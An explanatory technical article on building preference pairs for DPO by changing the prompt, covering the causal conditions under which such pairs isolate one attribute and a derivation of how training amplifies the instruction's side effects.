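# Whether responses to a changed prompt are a valid proxy for the preferences a model should learn

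## What is a preference pair made by changing the prompt?

A preference pair is a unit of training data for a language model. It consists of a query, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". To make a chat assistant more polite or cautious, for example, developers collect thousands of these pairs and train the model to favour the chosen responses. In the standard method, people label each pair by reading both responses and picking the one they like better.

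A developer can also make preference pairs by changing the prompt, which takes less work because nobody has to read the answers. For example, a model answers the query "Tell me about the capital of France", perhaps with several paragraphs on Paris. The same model then answers the query again with "be concise" added at the end. The developer stores both answers under the original query, marking the second as chosen and the first as rejected. *Aligning Large Language Models with Counterfactual DPO* (Butcher, 2024) describes the simplest form of this method and is the source of the example prompts.

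The bare prompt (Butcher's "control prompt") is the query alone. The styled prompt (Butcher's "treatment prompt") is the query plus an instruction about how to answer. A prompt-made pair is one whose responses come from different prompts and whose mark is determined by those prompts rather than by a judge. The intended attribute is the quality that the instruction is meant to change, here brevity.

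### How a model learns from pairs

Training needs a rule that turns "this one is better" into numbers. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response y to a query x a score r(x, y), called the reward, and sets the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ at

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

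where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes these scores as a latent reward, which nobody observes but which is assumed to underlie the choices of human labellers. The older way to use them is to train a reward model, a network that takes a query x and a response y and outputs a single number r(x, y), so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones. Its loss for one pair is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the chosen response (the winner) and y_l is the rejected one (the loser). Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards responses that the reward model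 scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains the language model on the pairs directly, with the loss

L = −E log σ( β log (π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log (π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ).

Here E is the average over all pairs, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters θ, writes response y to query x. π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Each fraction is the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response.

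At the first step the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, for every pair. The loss falls as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. It can fall even when both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one's probability drops faster. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the most weight in each update.

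The setting β (beta) controls how strongly the loss holds the model to the reference model, so a smaller β lets the model move further from it. Suppose training continues until the formula gives the chosen response a 90% chance of winning. The expression inside σ must then equal log 9, about 2.2. The two log-ratios have to differ by 4.4 if β = 0.5, and by 22 if β = 0.1, a common setting.

The formula's inputs are a query, two responses and a mark showing which response is preferred. The formula doesn't refer to brevity, and the word "concise" isn't in its inputs unless a response happens to contain it.

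### Which prompt goes with the answers

The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss each contain a single prompt, x, because they compare two responses to the same prompt. The usual DPO procedure meets this condition, since the reference model produces both responses to one prompt and people then label them. The responses in the pair about France came from two different prompts, so someone has to choose which one to record as x.

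Butcher records the bare prompt for both responses, so training treats the concise answer as a reply to "Tell me about the capital of France" alone. In Butcher's word, this "fools" DPO. If the data kept "be concise" in the prompt, the model would learn to be concise when asked, which it can already do, since it produced the concise answer used for training. Without the instruction, the loss falls only if the concise answer becomes more likely relative to the long one for a query that doesn't mention length, so the model learns to be concise by default.

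Butcher describes four configurations. They differ in where the two responses come from, and one also differs in the prompt attached to the pair.

| Configuration | Source of chosen response | Source of rejected response | Prompt attached in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual DPO, encouraging | Query + wanted style | Bare query | Bare query |
| Counterfactual DPO, discouraging | Bare query | Query + unwanted style | Bare query |
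| Contrastive DPO | Query + wanted style | Query + unwanted style | Bare query |
| Instruction negation | Bare query | Query + unwanted instruction | Query + unwanted instruction |

The France example uses the encouraging version. The discouraging version is useful because some qualities are hard to get by asking for them. Butcher argues that an instruction such as "avoid hallucinations" may do very little, since models don't invent facts because they lack an instruction not to. Getting a model to invent things is much easier, and the invented answer can then be the rejected response in a pair with an ordinary one.

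Contrastive DPO uses one instruction to generate the preferred response and another to generate the rejected one. To train a model to write harsh summaries, Butcher paired summaries written under "Be highly critical, pointing out flaws and weaknesses" with summaries written under an instruction to be sycophantic and supportive. Training attaches each summary to a prompt other than the one it was written for.

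Instruction negation reverses the substitution. In Butcher's example, the prompt asks for a summary and adds the order "Speak in the style of a pirate." The chosen response is a plain summary, which the model wrote from a prompt without the order, and the rejected response is in pirate talk. In training, both responses are paired with the prompt that includes the order, so the model learns to ignore an instruction it would otherwise have followed. The serious use is to make a model ignore instructions that a developer does not want users to be able to give, such as a request to slant a news article against some group.

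Butcher recommends the contrastive version if the model can reliably be made to follow both the wanted and the unwanted style, and the encouraging version if it can follow only the wanted one. If it can follow only the unwanted style, the paper again recommends the encouraging version, which must be a slip for the discouraging one, given the argument about hallucination. Butcher also warns that the queries have to be varied, because pairs made only from summarisation requests will probably change only the summaries.

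### Where the method comes from

The idea of dropping the instruction and keeping its effect is older than DPO. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had a prompt of 4,600 words, made up of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. It improved the model's behaviour but took up room in every exchange. So they trained the model to behave without the prompt as it behaved with it, and called this context distillation. The loss is

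L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ),

where p₀ is the initial model, C the prompt, X a piece of text, p_θ the model in training, and D_KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This differs from training on the prompt itself. After a prompt that counts from 1 to 63, a model expects 64. A model trained on that list as data does not expect to begin at 64; it has learned that lists of this sort are common. Context distillation preserves the first effect. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) applied the same step to task instructions: the model answers with the instructions in view, then trains on its own final answers with the instructions removed.

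Context distillation has no rejected response. AI-feedback labelling does, and it can produce preference pairs without human labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model produce two responses to the same harmful prompt, then asked a model, as a multiple-choice question, which response better satisfied a written principle. About ten such principles replaced the tens of thousands of human labels usually needed, although people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. These are not prompt-made pairs, because a judge labels them after reading both responses.

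*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) combined the two lines of work. Yang and colleagues argued that in AI-feedback labelling, two responses to one prompt are often about equally good, so the judge's preference is mostly noise. In one of their examples, both responses help a user with an unethical aim, and the judge assigns them probabilities of 0.577 and 0.422. About 60% of the judge's preferences in their data were even less decisive. RLCD instead generates the two responses from opposed prompts, made for instance by inserting "harmless response" or "harmful response" just before the assistant's turn. It marks the response to the favourable prompt as chosen without checking it, then trains a reward model on the pairs. Yang and colleagues described a trade-off in which the labels are right more often but the pairs contain fewer close calls.

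Butcher's paper, which does not cite RLCD, applied much the same contrast to DPO a few months later. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) applied it to character training, the part of a chat model's training that shapes its manner and apparent values. The paper uses eleven personas, each with a constitution of about ten first-person statements ("I am not afraid to gently tease…"). A teacher model with the constitution in its prompt wrote the chosen responses, and the model in training wrote the rejected ones from the bare prompt. This is the encouraging configuration, except that the two sides come from different models as well as different prompts.

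The technique is also used in product work. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, needed refusals of unsafe requests for a small chat model developed at Bilibili, a Chinese video company. They compared refusals written by people with refusals the model produced when a system message told it to refuse, and chose the model's own. The human-written refusals were text the model was unlikely to produce, and training towards them made it refuse too much and forget other abilities. Butcher varies the style, while other researchers vary the task. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes MUSC, a method that randomly deletes some requirements from a complex instruction and pairs a response to the shortened instruction with a response to the full one, so that the intended attribute is obedience to the deleted requirements.

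Context distillation has continued to develop without preference pairs. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) had the model write its own answers without the prompt, then trained it token by token towards what a prompted teacher would have written. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used the same approach to instil a written constitution without labelled data. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) combined context distillation with synthetic documents and with reinforcement learning under a judge given the constitution. These methods have no rejected response, but like methods that use pairs, they assume that a prompted response is a good training target.

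### Why people use it

The obvious reason to make pairs by changing the prompt is that it costs less than collecting human judgments. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) lists a widely used set of human preferences with 170,000 conversations. A person had to mark the better reply in each one. Butcher's experiments each used 1,000 samples and ran on a single consumer graphics card. If developers change the goal, they can write a new instruction and generate new pairs the same day.

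Changing the prompt also makes it possible to target a specific quality. The instruction names the quality and is meant to produce a response that has it. People who choose between two responses choose for whatever reasons they have, and if a model's responses seldom differ in that quality, we learn little about it from their choices. This method also requires no judge model, which saves computation and avoids having to fit two long responses into one context.

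### What would make such a pair valid

When a preference pair is made by changing the prompt, its label is a prediction of which response is better, and nobody has read the responses to check it. The prediction can be wrong in three ways, and a pair that passes a test for one may fail a test for another.

Sometimes changing the prompt has almost no effect on the intended attribute. One of Butcher's experiments aimed for a summariser that leaves out names, so the prompt for the rejected summaries told the model to include the full name of every person and place. But the model already included names by default, so the instruction changed its summaries very little, and few of the rejected summaries showed anything the bare prompt would not have produced.

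Changing the prompt can also have side effects, which are changes to the response that the prompt didn't request. For example, "Be concise" may also remove a caveat, a friendly opening or an offer of further help. If a side effect appears on the chosen side in some pairs and the rejected side in others, it will tend to cancel out over many pairs. If it appears consistently on one side, it becomes a confound. The model can then reduce the loss just as well by learning the confound as by learning brevity, because the loss has no term for what the developer meant.

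Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of training on such a difference in *CantoneseLLM v2*, though theirs came from a selection rule rather than a prompt. They required the chosen response in every pair to be longer than the rejected one. On their benchmark, where the model was instructed to reply with a single letter, the share of replies that did so fell from 70% before DPO to 10% after it. They traced the fall to the length rule.

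The changed response may not be what people want. When a person marks a pair, the reward r at least reflects that person's preference, but the France pair reflects only the developer's guess that short answers are better. Cheng and colleagues started from the opposite guess, that detailed answers are better. For each query, they drew two candidate responses under a prompt that demanded extreme detail and two under a plain prompt, then had a judge model score them all. For the smaller of their two models, the plain response won on 54.2% of the queries and the detailed one on 19.9%, with the rest tied. Labels based on the prompt would therefore have marked the response the judge considered worse as the chosen one on more than half of that model's queries. Cheng and colleagues concluded that such a label "is thus not a quality label" and selected their pairs by score instead. The judge was another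 language model, so this is weak evidence about human taste. Part of the gap may also be a side effect, since the demand for detail went with much lower scores for complete reasoning (1.7 against 3.0 out of 5).

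## What must hold for the difference between two responses to isolate one attribute?

A prompt-made pair is a small experiment in which the developer keeps the model and the query the same, changes the instruction, and compares the two responses.

The design works well as an experiment on the prompt. In a medical trial, each patient either takes the drug or goes without it. Statisticians call the results of these two options potential outcomes. Researchers can observe only one of them per patient, so they assign the drug at random. A language model can answer the same query under both prompts, so the developer sees both outcomes. Because the answers share a query, the query can't explain the difference between them. Chance can still produce a difference, since models choose words partly at random, but its effect averages out over many samples.

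*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) makes a related point about the people who rate texts. If researchers assign texts to readers at random, a difference in average ratings must come from the texts rather than from who read them. But the difference reflects each text as a whole, so random assignment doesn't show whether readers liked the brevity, the tone or the facts.

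### From the prompt to the attribute

The developer wants to know about brevity, but the experiment measures the effect of the words "be concise". In a causal graph, where arrows run from causes to effects, one arrow runs from the prompt to the intended attribute and another from the prompt to the side effects. Both shape the response, and both would influence a person who judged it. In a prompt-made pair, another arrow runs directly from the prompt to the label, because the developer labels each response by the prompt that produced it.

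The pair isolates brevity only if the prompt changes the response through brevity alone. Statisticians call an assumption of this form an exclusion restriction. Write A(1) for the intended attribute under the styled prompt and S(1) for every other feature of the response, with A(0) and S(0) for the same things under the bare prompt. The exclusion assumption is then S(1) = S(0) for every query. If a reader's reward is some function f(A, S), the gap between the two responses splits into two parts:

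f(A(1), S(1)) − f(A(0), S(0)) = [f(A(1), S(0)) − f(A(0), S(0))] + [f(A(1), S(1)) − f(A(1), S(0))].

The first bracket is the value of brevity with everything else unchanged. The second is the value of the side effects, which is zero if exclusion holds. Suppose, for illustration, that brevity is worth 1 point to a reader and losing a caveat subtracts 0.8. The concise answer is then worth 0.2 more, so under the Bradley-Terry model the reader picks it 55% of the time, compared with 73% if only brevity had changed. Nobody could recover the 1 and the 0.8 from the 0.2. The prompt-made label doesn't record even the 0.2, since it marks the concise answer as chosen every time.

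Training can live with something weaker than exact equality, since only a consistent lean in S becomes a confound.

*The Confounder Trap* (2026), a paper on experiments that use text as the treatment, also separates the effect of assigning a label to a document from the effect of changing the attribute that readers perceive while the document's other attributes stay fixed. Those other attributes can change even with a more precise tool than an instruction. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) generated texts by amplifying single features inside a language model, and they still warn that such steering is rarely "surgical".

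Feldman and colleagues explain why measuring everything else about the text and controlling for it statistically fails. A numerical representation rich enough to capture the side effects also reveals which texts received the treatment, leaving no similar treated and untreated texts to compare. A poorer representation misses some of the side effects. They instead remove the information about the treatment from the representation before using it as a control, which improved their estimates in simulations.

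Different wordings of the same request may also have different side effects. A developer can ask for brevity with "be concise", "answer in two sentences" or "I'm in a hurry", so "the effect of brevity" isn't a single quantity until someone fixes the wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call every such edit a compound treatment because it combines the factor of interest with the words that express it. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and in 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. Most of the apparent sensitivity to gender was therefore sensitivity to any edit. A clear gender bias did survive the same comparison when models guessed people's occupations from biographies. The paraphrase result suggests that part of the difference between a bare and a styled response in a preference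 pair may have little to do with what the instruction asks for.

### The same problem in surveys

Political scientists have met this problem in survey experiments, where they show people a short invented scenario, randomly vary one fact in it, and compare the answers. For example, to find out whether citizens are less willing to attack a democracy, they describe a country that is building nuclear weapons, call it either "a democracy" or "not a democracy", and ask about support for a strike. Random assignment makes the two groups of respondents alike, but the countries they imagine may still differ in more than whether they are democracies.

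In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) call the missing condition information equivalence. Two versions of a scenario meet it if they leave each respondent with the same beliefs about everything except the fact the researchers meant to vary. In symbols, B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every respondent, where Z is the version and B is the respondent's background beliefs. They derive this condition, which has the same form as S(1) = S(0), from the exclusion restriction. If it fails, the measured effect need not be related to the one the researchers want.

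They tested it on 3,080 Americans in July 2015. After reading the scenario, respondents answered questions about ten background attributes of the country, including its region, wealth, religion and alliance with the United States. The questions were about the country ten years earlier, to discourage respondents from thinking that its form of government had caused these attributes. With the basic scenario, the two groups differed on all ten. Respondents who read "a democracy" pictured a richer, whiter, more Christian country with closer ties to the United States.

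Dafoe and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a realistic Bayesian model. People know roughly which attributes go together in the world, so when they learn one, they revise their beliefs about the others. The model predicts that people will revise their beliefs about the same attributes that would confound a study of real countries.

The experiment compared three remedies:

- Telling respondents that the scenario was general and about no specific country had no visible effect.
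- Adding details about trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences on those attributes and close relatives, but left large differences in region, wealth, religion, race and oil reserves.
- A story in which chance decided the form of government worked best. An officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president dies and the army takes over, and in the other the president survives and so does the democracy.

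A reader who thinks that the path of a bullet decided whether a country stayed democratic has no reason to infer anything about its region or religion. However, the story applies only to countries where one death could end democracy, and surviving an attack might make a president more likeable. Stories that rely on chance also need careful wording. In a study of childcare benefits, Dafoe and colleagues found that a lottery for places reduced the differences in background beliefs but did not remove them, perhaps because people told that they had won assumed there were many places.

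In every version of the nuclear scenario, respondents were less willing to attack the democracy. When information equivalence fails, a conclusion is no longer justified, but it may still be true.

In the text that language models learn from, short answers come from particular kinds of writer in particular settings. Asking a model to "be concise" could therefore also make its responses blunter, for the same reason that "a democracy" makes people think of Europe. If so, the most likely side effects of an instruction are the qualities that usually accompany the requested one in ordinary text.

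### What a changed price does to a simulated customer

Marketing research provides evidence that models fill in unstated facts in this way. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) tested whether a language model can stand in for shoppers in a pricing experiment. They priced each of 40 grocery and household products at eleven levels, from zero to twice the regular price. They told gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, that it was a customer who saw the product at that price, and asked whether it would buy. They collected 50 answers at each price. As a benchmark, they asked 1,000 Americans about the same products at randomly drawn prices.

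Demand among people fell as the price rose, but the simulated demand curve rose first and then fell, even excluding the unusual case of a free product. To see why, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in facts that the prompt left blank. When they raised the product's price, the model also raised the price the customer had last paid, the price of a competing brand and the number of days until the product expired. These things do move together in data from real shops, but an experiment should change only the product's price, and the model was in effect describing a different shopping situation at each price.

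Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, express this as a formula. Let L be the traits that the prompt specifies for a simulated person, X the full set of traits, and a the treatment. A randomised trial averages people's responses over P(X | L), the same population in both arms. A simulation averages simulated responses over P(X | a, L), which can change with the treatment. They tested for this change by asking simulated users about things that the treatment could not affect, such as their race, and found it in several major families of models.

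Gui and Toubia tried to remedy this by writing the missing facts into the prompt. Specifying demographic details for 500 simulated customers per product improved the curve but didn't fully correct it. When they also set the competing brand's price for Coca-Cola, the simulated customers compared only the two prices, buying if Coca-Cola cost no more than the rival and otherwise refusing. Real shoppers often don't notice the rival's price, but mentioning it in the prompt had made it artificially salient, an effect psychologists call focalism. Economists control for a variable after people have made their choices, whereas a control in a prompt is present while the model is choosing and can change how it chooses.

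Using a separate panel of real consumers, they added personal details step by step and measured the average gap between predicted and actual purchase probabilities. With 14 demographic facts, the gap was 0.225. Adding a score for how freely the person spends money cut it to 0.097, but adding further details, up to 30 in all, raised it to 0.193. Lin, Yun and colleagues similarly found that adding traits relevant to the treatment and the outcome reduced the bias, while less relevant traits had inconsistent effects and sometimes increased it.

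Gui and Toubia attribute the problem to ambiguous prompts. The prompt "the product is priced at $5, do you buy?" could mean either what a customer does if an experimenter sets the price to $5, written P(Y | do(D)), or what a customer does on finding the price at $5, written P(Y | D). In the second case, the price is also a clue to the kind of shop. If the correct answers differ, any single answer is wrong for at least one of the questions. A better model can't fix this, because the prompt doesn't specify which question is meant.

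Their remedy is to reveal the design by adding to the prompt that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer doesn't know this. Prediction errors fell for every model tested, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. Removing the ambiguity made a correct answer possible but didn't make it likely. The average error for gpt-4o-mini fell from 0.532 to 0.397, and its forecasts were still very poor.

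Revealing the experimental design also reduced error after further training. Gui and Toubia trained gpt-4o-mini on the human answers for some product groups and tested it on the others. The error was 0.134 when the design was hidden in both training and test prompts, and 0.113 when it was revealed in both. When they mixed in irrelevant Amazon purchase records, the error rose to 0.233 with the design hidden, compared with 0.120 with it revealed. Most of this difference came from revealing the design at test time, since a model trained with the design hidden had an error of 0.126 when the test prompt revealed it.

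The comparison is flawed because it changes the model's role along with applying the remedy. The original prompt tells the model that it is a customer, while the revised one tells it that it is an expert in predicting customers, so some of the gain may come from the new role.

### Would revealing the design help with preference pairs?

"Be concise" is ambiguous in Gui and Toubia's sense. It can mean the answer a concise writer would give, or the answer the model would have given anyway, made shorter. A preference pair needs the second. A developer could make this clear by telling the model that someone will compare its response with an ordinary one, and that the two should differ only in length, with the same facts, caveats and tone. This part of the remedy also applies here and requires only a longer instruction.

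A shop can change the price of a can without changing the can, but nobody can cut an answer from 200 words to 40 without leaving something out. If the developer instructs the model to keep the caveats, it may drop the examples instead. For an attribute like brevity, the developer has to decide which losses are part of the attribute and which are side effects, and no wording of the prompt can settle that. Switching to British spelling comes much closer to changing one attribute alone.

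An instruction to "keep everything else the same" also means little if the model can't see the ordinary answer. Showing it that answer turns the task into rewriting, which has side effects that the double-rewrite estimator RATE is meant to cancel. Telling a model to preserve its caveats could make them more salient, so that it gives them more space than it would have unprompted, much as the simulated customers fixed on the rival's price.

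Gui and Toubia could check their remedy against the choices of 1,000 people, but no such benchmark exists for what the concise version of an answer should contain. Revealing the design therefore seems to be an easy improvement whose size nobody knows in advance. The survey work suggests a variant in which the prompt gives a reason for brevity that carries no information about the reader, such as a display that fits only forty words. This reason would serve the same purpose as the path of the bullet in the survey story.

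### What a reward model needs from its data

Isolating the effect of one attribute within a pair is not enough for a reward model, which must also score responses that nobody has compared. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for this, treating the query and its two responses as the treatment and the preference label as the outcome. Applied directly to texts, this approach requires every possible combination of them to have some chance of appearing, which is infeasible for language. The paper therefore states the requirement for latent features of the texts, such as truthfulness, tone or length.

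| Assumption | What it requires | In prompt-made pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | The recorded label is the person's actual preference between the two texts | Broken, since no person has compared them |
| Unconfoundedness | Nothing unobserved influences both the texts and the label | Users can't confound the data, but the prompt determines both |
| Latent sufficiency | The features capture everything that affects the reward | Depends on the readers and the features, whichever way the pairs are made |
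| Latent positivity (overlap) | Every combination of features has some chance of appearing | Broken where a side effect always accompanies the attribute |

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar worry that unconfoundedness can fail when users write their own queries and then judge the answers. Medical experts ask specialised questions and also like technical answers, so a reward model may learn that everyone likes jargon. Prompt-made pairs avoid this problem because the same rule labels every query. But they introduce another common cause, the styled prompt, which both produces the chosen response and determines its label. Butcher's method then stores both responses under the bare prompt, so the styled prompt is missing from the training data.

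Statistical adjustment does little to isolate one attribute. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) corrects DPO for observed influences, such as whether labellers were judging helpfulness or harmlessness, by averaging the loss over the possible values of that influence. When a pair of responses is made by changing the prompt, the prompts completely determine the label, so holding them constant leaves no variation in the label to explain. The paper also excludes variables that the treatment affects, because conditioning on them can create false correlations. If the prompt is the treatment, length and tone are such variables.

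Overlap matters most in practice, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of losing it. They took responses that already had scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, and defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They then trained reward models on sets of 15,000 pairs that differed in how strongly the gaps in the two scores were correlated.

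| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same kind of pairs | Accuracy, pairs where the two scores conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The damage barely shows on data that resembles the training data. It appears when the features no longer vary together, and a test set made the same way as the training set won't contain many such cases. The correlation in the full, unmanipulated dataset was 0.63.

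Their geometric argument explains the decline. Only pairs in which the two features favour different responses can teach the model how to weigh one feature against the other. If the gaps in the two features follow a normal distribution centred on zero with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π. That gives 50% at ρ = 0, 28% at 0.63, 14% at 0.9 and none at 1. Pairs made by changing the prompt can have a lower share than the formula predicts, because their gaps don't centre on zero. For example, if an instruction shortens nearly every answer and removes its caveat, the two features will favour different responses in almost no pairs.

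Better training methods can't make up for the missing cases. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on data in which some labels rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness, and varied how strongly the query type predicted which standard applied. They compared a plain model with two designed to resist this confound. At intermediate levels of correlation, the two redesigned models did better than the plain one on queries paired with the standard that was unusual for their type. When the query type predicted the standard perfectly, all three scored between 53% and 55% on those queries, little better than guessing.

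They recommend collecting pairs whose responses differ in a single latent feature, and they list Butcher's paper among earlier attempts to use causal ideas to address spurious correlations. A prompt-made pair that satisfied the exclusion assumption would be such a pair. It would also avoid most of the overlap problem. A caveat present in both responses adds the same amount to both scores, at least where the features contribute separately, so the model can't lower its loss by learning to penalize caveats.

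## What does preference training learn from such pairs?

Under ideal conditions, this question has an exact answer. Take one query. Let q(y) be the probability that the model writes response y to the bare prompt, and p(y) the probability that it writes y to the styled prompt. The developer samples one response from each prompt, marks the one from p as chosen and the one from q as rejected, and stores both under the bare query. DPO then moves the model from q to

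π(y) ∝ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)]^(1/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". At β = 1 the right-hand side is just p, so the trained model answers the bare query as it used to answer the styled one. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, and everything the instruction changed about the responses, intended or not, changes much further than the prompt alone took it.

### The reward behind the labels

The derivation starts with the labels. Suppose we see the two responses in a pair, a and b, without their marks. Either the styled prompt produced a and the bare prompt produced b, which has probability p(a)q(b), or it happened the other way round, with probability p(b)q(a). The probability that a is the chosen response is therefore

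P(a ≻ b) = p(a)q(b) / (p(a)q(b) + p(b)q(a)).

Dividing the top and bottom by q(a)q(b) turns this into

P(a ≻ b) = σ( log[p(a)/q(a)] − log[p(b)/q(b)] ).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward

r(y) = log[p(y)/q(y)] + c.

The constant c can be anything, because only differences between rewards matter. The fit is exact, even though the Bradley-Terry model describes judges' choices and no judge compared these pairs. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves this step for pairs labeled by source. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) explains the older statistical result that a logistic regression trained to tell samples of p from samples of q learns the ratio of the two densities. *BSO* (2026), a paper on safety training, describes DPO in the same terms.

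So the reward measures how strongly a response suggests that it came from the styled prompt, rather than how well it shows the intended attribute. For example, suppose an instruction to be formal raises the share of formal answers from 30% to 80%, and the share that open with "Certainly" from 1% to 20%. If the two features vary independently, then with all else equal, formality raises an answer's reward by 2.2 and the opening raises it by 3.2. The opening has the larger effect because it is stronger evidence that the styled prompt was used.

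### From the reward to the trained model

DPO treats β log[π(y)/q(y)] as the reward, where π is the model in training and q is the reference model's distribution for the bare query. If training succeeds completely, this expression matches the reward that the labels imply:

β log[π(y)/q(y)] = log[p(y)/q(y)] + c.

Dividing by β and removing the logarithms gives the formula at the start of this section. The two prompts determine the gap in reward, so if β is one tenth as large, the log-ratio must be ten times as large to match that gap.

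The result has been published in a different setting. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduces SPIN, which trains a model to prefer human-written answers to its own. One of its theorems gives the same formula, with the human answers in place of p and a parameter λ in place of β. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, prove a more general version for any preference data. In their version, the trained model's odds between two responses equal the reference model's odds times the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. Neither paper is about prompts, but the proofs don't depend on where p comes from, so p can be the same model with an instruction added.

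If a different model writes the chosen responses, as the teacher did in *Open Character Training*, p is that model's distribution. The ratio p/q reflects every difference between the two models as well as the effect of the instruction.

At β = 1 the formula gives π = p, the same policy that context distillation produces, so the rejected responses don't affect the final policy. But β usually isn't 1. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, which correspond to exponents of 10 and 2.

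### An example with numbers

Suppose again that the instruction asks for a formal tone and raises the share of formal answers from 30% to 80%. As a side effect, it raises the share of short answers from 30% to 50%. Under each prompt, formality and length are independent, and the prompts differ in no other way.

The formula then applies to each feature separately, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a short answer are 30 to 70, or 0.43, under the bare prompt and 1 under the styled prompt, so the instruction multiplies them by 2.33. Training multiplies the bare-prompt odds by 2.33^(1/β). At β = 0.5 they become 0.43 × 2.33² = 2.33, which means 70% of answers are short. At β = 0.1 they become about 2,050 to 1.

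| Feature | Bare prompt | Styled prompt | Trained, β = 1 | Trained, β = 0.5 | Trained, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal tone | 30% | 80% | 80% | 97.4% | practically 100% |
| Short answer | 30% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 99.95% |

Under the styled prompt, the side effect is clearly weaker than the intended effect, since half the answers are still long. After training at β = 0.1, the two effects are almost equally strong. A developer who read a few dozen styled answers and decided that a modest change in length was acceptable would get a model that almost never writes a long answer.

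Side effects too small to notice can also become large. If the instruction had raised the share of short answers from 30% to only 32%, a sample of several hundred answers would not reliably show the increase. Under the formula, training at β = 0.1 would still raise the share to 52%. Features that the instruction makes rarer become rarer still after training. A caveat that appears in 50% of bare answers and 40% of styled ones would appear in only 1.7% of the trained model's answers.

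This arithmetic might explain why Butcher's name-removal model left out more names than the prompt that produced its training data.

### The other configurations

The same two steps work for all four of Butcher's configurations. Here p₊ is the distribution under a wanted style, and p₋ is the distribution under an unwanted one.

| Configuration | Reward, up to a constant | Trained model, up to scale | At β = 1 |
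| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encouraging | log(p₊/q) | q · (p₊/q)^(1/β) | p₊ |
| Discouraging | log(q/p₋) | q · (q/p₋)^(1/β) | q²/p₋ |
| Contrastive (two opposed styles) | log(p₊/p₋) | q · (p₊/p₋)^(1/β) | q · p₊/p₋ |
| Instruction negation | log(q/p₋) | p₋ · (q/p₋)^(1/β) | q |

The discouraging row agrees with a formula that Won and colleagues derive by working backward from a given target. They assume that the chosen responses come from the reference model and ask which rejected responses would lead DPO to that target.

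With two opposed styles, the model doesn't end up imitating the wanted style, even at β = 1. Suppose 30% of answers to the bare prompt are formal, compared with 80% of answers to "be formal" and 10% of answers to "be casual". Training at β = 1 raises the formal share to 94%, higher than under either instruction. Side effects that both instructions share cancel out. If adding any instruction about tone shortens answers by the same amount, p₊/p₋ doesn't depend on length, and training leaves length at the bare prompt's level. Side effects add up when the two instructions shift answers in opposite directions.

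Instruction negation has a different reference distribution, p₋, because the pair keeps the unwanted instruction in its prompt. At β = 1, the trained model responds to "Speak in the style of a pirate" as if the instruction weren't there. At smaller β, anything more common in pirate talk than in ordinary answers, such as exclamation marks or jokes, becomes rarer than in an ordinary answer when the instruction is in the prompt.

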